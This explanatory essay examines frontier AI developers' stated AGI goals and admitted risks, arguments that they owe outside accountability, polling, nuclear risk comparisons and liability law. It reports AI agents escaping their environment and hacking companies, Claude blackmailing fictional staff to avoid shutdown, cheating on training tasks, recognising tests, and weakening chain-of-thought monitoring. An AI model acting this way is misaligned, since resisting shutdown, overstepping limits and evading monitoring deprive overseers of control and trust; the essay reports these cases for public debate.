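# AI companies that say they are building AGI, and the calls to hold them accountable and slow the growth of computing power

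## What the companies say they are building, and what they say could go wrong

A handful of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable AI systems in the world. The leading ones outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Several of the five name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal, meaning AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some aim past it, at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written at length, sometimes in the same document as the goal, that such systems could do catastrophic harm. Critics conclude that the companies should answer to outsiders for that risk, and some critics want the world's AI computing power to grow more slowly. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several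 of these companies were themselves asking governments to set the pace of development.

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of operations and a chip by how many it performs per second. A training run that kept 10,000 chips busy for 100 days, with each chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would use roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

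Developers want so much compute because more of it has, so far, reliably produced more capable models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei recalls that he and his Anthropic co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, known as "scaling laws". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that his company became convinced of it in about 2017 and then sought far more compute than it had planned on.

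Developers train these systems by repeating a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, rather than writing their behavior line by line. At scale, the result is too complicated for them to describe fully. This can lead to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The concern is greater with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human input. Progress would then depend mainly on how much compute was available, and people would have less say in each new generation.

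### OpenAI

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, is the earliest of the companies' statements. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. Its main worry was that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

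In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". The description no longer included an economic measure or the word "autonomous". The warnings were much blunter than in 2018. OpenAI listed misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption as risks. It acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It also wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do the world "grievous harm", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

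The same text contains several ideas that critics later took up. OpenAI thought companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, and it wanted major governments to have insight into the largest training runs. It did not think stopping development forever was possible or desirable. It also pointed to its own structure as a safeguard, which capped what shareholders could earn and let a nonprofit override the commercial side.

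In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in one sentence in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without defining AGI. The dangers he describes are mostly ones that other people would cause with the technology. For example, a few companies might keep control of superintelligence for themselves, or a very capable model might make it easier to create a new pathogen. He mentions technical alignment briefly. He neither repeats nor withdraws the promise to stop and assist a rival. Instead, he expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. He also calls OpenAI's old nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry", and promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change.

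Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave a more concrete list of OpenAI's goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also said that fully automating everything would be dangerous, and that the world should have an international body able to slow frontier development when necessary.

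Pachocki's September essay goes furthest. He expects, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he is concerned that no one is prepared for the consequences. His reasons are technical. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broader principles when its instructions conflict or when it faces a situation unlike any in its training. He regards value alignment as the long-term problem and describes two ways developers currently work on it.

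One approach is to reward a model during training when its actions fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well in typical cases but depends on training that covers enough kinds of situation. The other approach is to build on good behavior the model has already learned from its training text. That behavior can break down if the developer then trains the model hard on very difficult objectives, because the model can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

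Pachocki had a recent example of the first weakness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki said the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of scope.

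Since neither method of training is dependable, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring. Its reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize these steps, so that training doesn't directly encourage models to disguise their reasoning. Pachocki reports that monitoring the chain of thought is becoming less useful. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing anything down.

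He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He does not present this as the right collective choice. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI.

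OpenAI published a second, calmer post alongside the essay. In it, the company stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system (Fortune, 2026). Of the tasks its agents completed successfully in four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

### Anthropic

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "powerful AI" to mean a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use everything a person working remotely can use, and work alone for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but could operate machines and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two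 years away, or considerably further.

He explains the danger by asking the reader to play national security adviser on the day such a country appears, with a population of 50 million. He would worry about five things. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might hire its inhabitants. A dictator or a rogue company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. The speed of change could also destabilize societies in ways nobody foresaw.

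Amodei takes a middle position on misalignment, the risk that AI develops hostile aims. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of these behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and that the stakes rise as models become more capable. He rejects the view that AI will simply do what its makers ask, because developers have already seen their models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejects the claim that training inevitably produces a drive for power, which he considers a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof.

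He cites experiments on Anthropic's own model, Claude. In one, researchers told Claude that they were about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same. In another, Claude cheated on training tasks despite instructions not to, then began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad character. Anthropic fixed this by changing the instructions to permit the cheating. Testing before release may not catch such problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize that it was being tested, and when researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse.

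Amodei argues that the people able to make a biological weapon have mostly been highly trained, with careers to lose, and that few of them want to kill at random. An AI that could walk anyone through the process would remove that protection against terrorism. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, quotes his estimate of "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties possibly in the millions or more. It also quotes him ranking AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He thinks that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, civilization will find it very hard to impose any restraint on AI at all.

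Amodei believes that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In September 2026, he wrote in support of a colleague who was resigning over the race with OpenAI, and said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, Axios reported.

Anthropic's fullest statement on recursive self-improvement is *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on June 4, 2026. Its best-known figure is that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reach production, so it is more conservative than the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given in public, which includes scripts and experiments. The typical engineer was merging eight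 times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Building a model requires choosing what to try next as well as writing code, and there is less evidence that AI can make those choices well. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of its best model of April 2026 in 64%. On another 127 moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions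 only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark sketch three futures. Progress may stall, which they think is unlikely. AI may do most of the work of development while people keep choosing the direction, which they think the evidence supports. Or AI may take over all of development, including the choice of direction. They are least certain how alignment would go in that last case. Capable and well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have not. Alternatively, the rare misalignments of today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation of models, "until we lose control of them". Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

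Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the increase in AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, but does not represent a great leap (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic's post came a week after the company had filed confidentially to go public.

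### Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

Meta's stated aim is at least as ambitious as OpenAI's, but Meta admits less about the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring a personal version to everyone. He addressed the dangers only briefly, writing that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about which models it releases openly.

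Meta's much longer essay *The Future is for Everyone* followed in August 2026. In it, Zuckerberg says he is surprised that so many of the people developing AI are so full of "doom". He names risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, surveillance and the loss of human control over superintelligence, but proposes to treat them all as questions about the balance of power. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that the safest course is to spread superintelligence as widely as possible.

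Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg's argument redefines AI safety as a matter of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. The objection is fair, and Amodei had tried to answer the balance-of-power argument seven months earlier. He wrote that developers across the industry use similar training methods, so their systems may all fail in the same way at once, leaving no good ones to check the bad. Zuckerberg's essay also came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

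It is harder to tell where the other two companies stand. On its website, Google DeepMind looks forward to AI "and ultimately artificial general intelligence" driving one of the greatest transformations in history, and promises to build it safely and responsibly. The description names no particular danger, but this tells us little, since companies usually discuss risk in their technical papers rather than where they introduce themselves.

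SpaceXAI began in 2023 as xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, said then that the plan was to build "a good AGI" whose purpose would be to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired the firm effective February 2, 2026 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* gives a more modest mission, to build AI tools that help researchers solve complex problems. It mentions no danger, and the same caution applies. SpaceX did disclose a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around its chatbot, Grok, when it prepared to sell shares (Swift, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, 2026). Such disclosures tell investors about risks to the company rather than harm it could do to others.

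### Why the definitions matter

If a legislature or court held these companies to their own words and imposed a duty that began when a company built AGI, the duty would start at a different time for each company, and for some, nobody could say when.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by comparing AI with people across most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical, and the Charter leaves open whether a system that cannot lay bricks or nurse a patient would qualify. Amodei's definition does not require a physical body but sets a higher intellectual standard, so software could meet it without meeting OpenAI's. The reverse is also possible, since most paid work does not require the ability of a Nobel laureate. OpenAI's 2023 wording, "generally smarter than humans", includes no way to measure this. Zuckerberg opens his 2026 essay by describing superintelligence as "beyond human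 capacity", which is no easier to measure.

Axios reported that when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Axios still gave OpenAI's definition of AGI in the economic terms the company used in 2018. That same week, OpenAI reported how often people had to step in during its agents' longer tasks. Whether systems that need such help are "highly autonomous," as OpenAI's definition requires, is debatable, and no outside body is responsible for deciding.

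OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it depends partly on how AGI is defined. Somebody would have to find that the rival was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, value-aligned and safety-conscious. The Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to make any of those findings. A precise definition of AGI would settle only whether the rival was close to it.

Recursive self-improvement is no clearer as a trigger. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Anthropic said in June 2026 that "we are not there yet", even though Claude was already writing most of its code, because it reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI says it is moving toward recursive self-improvement and hopes to keep people in the loop, which would not meet Anthropic's definition.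 On the day OpenAI published its two September posts, the programmer Simon Willison joked that recursive self-improvement was the company's "new AGI" and noted that one of the posts used the abbreviation without spelling it out (Willison, 2026).

Even a clearly worded commitment can be dropped. Anthropic once pledged not to train any new AI system unless it could first guarantee that its safeguards were good enough. Nolan reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026, saying that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone.

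Outsiders could check parts of Amodei's list, such as how long a model can work alone and how many copies its owner can run. They could also check the size of a training run. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale", a threshold it did not tie to AGI. An inspector can measure scale in FLOP without first deciding what intelligence is.

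## The argument that an admitted danger creates a duty to answer for it

Critics of the AI companies have an argument that does not require anyone to settle what AGI is, or to know how dangerous it would be. It starts from what the companies themselves have said:

1. The companies are trying to build AGI, and some of them superintelligence.
2. They say that such systems could kill or disempower very many people.
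3. Those people have not consented to the risk.
4. Anyone who knowingly imposes such a risk on others must justify it to outsiders and accept their checks.

It follows that the companies must justify their work to outsiders and accept outside checks on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied the first two premises in writing, so even a reader who doubts that AGI is near can follow the argument. It applies less strongly to companies that admit less. Meta treats the loss of control as a question about the balance of power, and Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI name no danger in their mission statements. If the duty came only from the admission, a company could avoid it by keeping quiet, and the frankest company would have the greatest duty.

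Critics can avoid this by saying that the duty falls on any company that knows of the danger or ought to. Evidence of such knowledge extends beyond the two frankest companies. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI could start advancing too fast for people to understand or control it. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's vice president for AI safety were among them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noticed only one company conspicuously absent, SpaceXAI.

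### What its holders ask for

People who make this argument want quite different things. The mildest demand, which circulated among AI safety researchers in 2023, is only for an explanation. A company would state publicly that it is trying to build AGI and that this could cause human extinction, and it would name the facts about its situation that make going ahead the better choice. It would also say what observations would make it stop. Some supporters wanted numbers too, such as the company's estimate of the chance that its AI kills more than a billion people. Outsiders would gain no power over the company, but its reasons would be specific enough for them to check.

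William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, asks more of AI companies in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and looks for rules that would have guided him well even if he had been biased or misinformed. One is that a company facing a decision with a risk of disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can get, and at the very least involve people with no money or power at stake. Another is that a company should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders would not accept benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms. He might accept benefits ten times as large if independent reviewers had checked the case and the company was confident that its estimates were not off by a factor of ten.

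Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a company could offer, from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes." When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behavior without understanding its cause, because nobody then knows how many similar problems remain.

Saunders wants outsiders involved partly because of his own experience. OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities, left open whether the company would release a system it rated a "Critical" risk. That rating covered, for example, helping to create a new biological agent that could cause millions of deaths. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such a system unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive still made the final decision and could override the company's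 safety advisers.

OpenAI also had departing employees sign secret agreements under which they could lose vested equity, worth millions of dollars, if they criticized the company. It has since taken steps to undo this. Saunders points out that, under those agreements, OpenAI could have fired a safety adviser who disagreed with it and then kept that person from telling the public or the government.

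Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, wants governments to go much further. According to the record at openparliament.ca, he told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that AI companies' research departments advertise superintelligence as their primary goal. "This is not a secret operation," he said, and he concluded that governments could act now. He wants them first to prevent anyone, at home or abroad, from creating superintelligence, and then to regulate less extreme systems that have both useful and dangerous applications. The four premises would support a ban only if the companies, once asked, could not justify the risk.

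The July letter's signatories began by writing that AI could bring a dramatically better future "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, responded that the experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he wrote, "it'd be closed immediately".

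Soares is right about the burden of proof. When engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, the authorities keep it shut until they agree. The comparison is less useful for judging how much anyone knows about the danger. Engineers can test a bridge and calculate its strength from the properties of steel, whereas the estimates for AI are judgments about systems that do not yet exist. The comparison also favors the companies in one respect, because drivers can avoid a bridge they distrust, but people cannot avoid the risks of AI in the same way.

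The argument reached its largest audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew more than 115 million views. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

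The description of Anthropic fits the argument better of the two, because the fourth premise is about people who knowingly impose a risk. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead people to skip steps in overseeing the models. He asked for a coordinated slowdown. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* adds that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

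Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, backed Coxon, estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future AI capable of recursive self-improvement.

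Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

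These are personal estimates, and no company has adopted Hubinger's figure, but it is not an outlier. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

### Whether the public has consented

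Nobody has asked the people at risk for permission in any binding way. Polls are the nearest substitute, and those from the autumn of 2026 suggest that most Americans would attach conditions to their permission. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center ran from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten of all respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

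Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after that survey ended, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents in the same poll thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

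Most respondents did not want to end AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, the most popular was to slow down, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%).

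These polls weaken the claim that the public has accepted the risk by using chatbots, but they are far from showing that the public has refused it. They cover only American adults, while the risk falls on everyone, and people can be concerned about a risk and still think it worth taking.

The premise about consent also needs clarifying, because societies often impose risks without everyone's agreement. People who live under a flight path have not individually agreed to have aircraft overhead, but a legislature and a regulator set conditions on their behalf. The premise is more defensible if it means that no body with authority to represent the public has approved this risk.

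Polls offer some guidance on who that body might be. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, respondents most wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientists to determine how advanced AI develops. AI companies came fourth. Elected politicians would also be a difficult choice, since 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

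### How large a 10% risk is

Hubinger's estimate is easier to judge when compared with risks that regulators already handle. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, the yearly chance, p, must satisfy (1 − p)^10 = 0.9, so p is about 1%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for each reactor to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and is no longer intact. A 1% yearly risk is about 100 times higher.

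That factor of 100 depends on comparing the whole AI industry with a single reactor. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, and if each only just met the goal, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, almost the same as the figure for AI.

The greater difference is in the harm, since Hubinger's estimate concerns the death of everyone. Damage to a reactor core usually kills nobody, which is why NRC (1998) staff describe the core damage goal as subsidiary to the commission's health objectives. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, considered a plant that suffered a large, early release of radiation once every 100,000 years, with the most serious consequences analysts expected. The risk of early death was still more than 20,000 times below the NRC's health objective.

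It is fairer to compare risks of death. A table in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* lists the average American's yearly risk of dying as 0.87% from all causes and 0.014% from motor vehicles. A 1% yearly chance that AI kills everyone would more than double a typical person's chance of dying in a given year.

The two kinds of number also come from different methods. Reactor analysts base their estimates on the ways a plant's parts can fail. Nobody has a comparable model for superintelligence, so Hubinger's figure is an expert's judgment. The risk would also vary from year to year, since he thinks today's models are fairly safe. And it would be wrong to say that AI companies are "over the nuclear limit", because the NRC's policy is to use its safety goals in a general sense, not to decide individual licenses.

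Nuclear regulators publicly state how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told NDTV that governments should likewise "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Saunders suggests one such level, using the first atomic test in 1945 as his example. Before the test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high to go ahead. Hubinger's figure for the decade is at least 100 times that.

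### Rivals and benefits

The companies' main defense is that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. Coxon said Anthropic operates on this theory, and Marks cited both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons that companies keep building. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes each of the main chief executives wants to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries, saying "We can't pause" because China won't.

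This may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse scrutiny, because it rests on factual claims that outsiders could check. Saunders lists most of them: whether the rival is really close or stays close only by copying the leader, how much worse it would be if the rival won, and whether anyone has seriously tried to negotiate. He also wants a company to write down in advance the conditions under which it would leave the race.

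The companies' own answers may be unreliable, because several of them can believe that they are the responsible one, and they cannot all be right. Coxon told Axios that inside Anthropic there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing ahead.

The defense is stronger against checks that slow only the company that accepts them. A rule that applied equally to every American developer would remove most of that disadvantage at home. Competition from abroad would remain, and how much it matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

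A company might also argue that the benefits are worth the risk. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could increase abundance and speed up science, and if powerful AI cured major diseases, a delay would lead to more deaths. But someone has to weigh the benefits against the risks, and a company that expects to earn a great deal from the technology is badly placed to do that alone. The companies have also not yet persuaded the public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good.

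### Whether the warnings are sales talk

Some critics reject the argument's second premise. They think the companies exaggerate the danger because customers will want a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) lays out a suggestive timeline. Within about two weeks, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidentially to go public, and then called for the ability to pause frontier development. On June 9, five days after the call, it released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

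Rivals and officials have made the same accusation. Sam Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company of using talk of risk to win rules that would protect its position. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press in September thought both companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

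The timing shows that the companies had a motive, but it does not show that they were insincere. OpenAI wrote about the danger of a careless race in 2018, long before it prepared to sell shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but calling a company irresponsible is unlikely to raise its value.

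Supporters of accountability also reply that the companies should answer for their conduct whether or not their warnings are sincere. They are creating a grave danger if the warnings are true, and misleading the public, and soon their shareholders, if they know the warnings are false. As Nolan notes, US securities rules require both companies to disclose their risks to investors before they go public.

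This argument is sound but incomplete, because the two cases call for different remedies. A company that invents a danger should have to correct the record and perhaps compensate the people it misled, but nobody would need to inspect its training runs or limit its chips.

A third possibility is that the companies believe their warnings and are wrong. In June, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called Anthropic's report from that month a "bait and switch" because its evidence was mostly about faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself. The same month, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that today's language models lack the physical understanding that AGI would need. In September, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems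 in mathematics. That makes it harder to dismiss the warnings on the ground that the models are weak, though it doesn't show that AI can run its own development.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects the prediction but still wants action. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that he doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten humanity's existence. He is angry anyway, because people at the company say that they are building something they believe could kill everyone and do not intend to stop. He also sees a smaller danger that already exists, from agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision.

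Newport thinks companies could stop work on such agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. That seems doubtful, at least for OpenAI, whose plans include an automated AI researcher that would need to work for long periods.

His anger has a sound basis. If a man fires a gun at a stranger, believing it is loaded, he has done something seriously wrong even if the chamber is empty. Similarly, a company that goes ahead with what it believes is a 10% risk to everyone owes an explanation, whether or not its estimate is right. Inspection is justified too, because outsiders have no other good way to learn whether the company is mistaken. But the case for expensive restraints, such as slowing the growth of computing power, depends on how likely the danger really is, and the companies' belief is only one piece of evidence about that.

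### Whether the companies act as they speak

Critics have also compared the warnings with what the companies do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, posted that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort, reported by Axios, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. Yet OpenAI wrote in 2023 that independent audits before release were important.

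OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it did not have one yet, saying "that's the big issue. And we're not alone in this." Neither statement addresses the audits. OpenAI might have a better defense in the proposal for a federal framework that it published in June, since a company can reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones. That defense would be convincing only if OpenAI supported mandatory federal audits.

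Both companies have also kept building models, though they paused some training to investigate unauthorized actions by their models. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training on August 28 a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Executives at both companies deny that safety and capability conflict. They say more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, and they hope such models will help make later ones safe. They concede that the consequences can be more severe when a more powerful model does go wrong.

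The Fudan analysts think Anthropic's June releases clash with its call for a pause. The criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic had offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and they had not.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should be free to (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard does not want to slow AI down, but he argued that a company that does should start with itself. Anthropic instead used its best model for its own research, and had announced hidden measures to make the model less useful to outsiders working on frontier language models.

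Under Howard's rule, a competitor could still use the best model to build a better one and take the lead, so he was wrong to think that the frontier would, by definition, not advance. But the complaint about consistency doesn't depend on that claim.

Anthropic said that recent models can speed up their own development, and that it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed away from the policy after an outcry from researchers. The change addressed the hidden restrictions on outsiders, but not Howard's objection to Anthropic's own use of the model.

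Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said in a November video for investors that the company's Mythos model had got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days. Similar work used to take dozens of engineers months. Anthropic also told investors that it expects such progress to speed up as it approaches recursive self-improvement. In June, it had written that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Both statements may well be true, but together they mean that Anthropic has a financial interest in a development it says the world may need to slow.

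## Ways to make developers answer for the risk

No single US law holds an AI company accountable for the danger it says its technology poses. In December 2026, outsiders had only partial tools: lawsuits, disclosure laws in a few states, the EU's AI Act, inspectors the companies had chosen to let in, consumer and securities law, and the companies' own governing documents. Many of these take effect only after someone has been hurt, which is a serious weakness when the danger could affect everyone.

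### Liability

Anyone injured by an AI system can sue its developer under tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of reasonable care as a formula. In its modern reading, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than P × L, where L is the loss and P is how much the precaution would have reduced its probability. By this formula, a threat to everyone's life justifies very expensive precautions. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a little less than US agencies commonly use, the loss is $80 quadrillion. Removing even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $80 billion.

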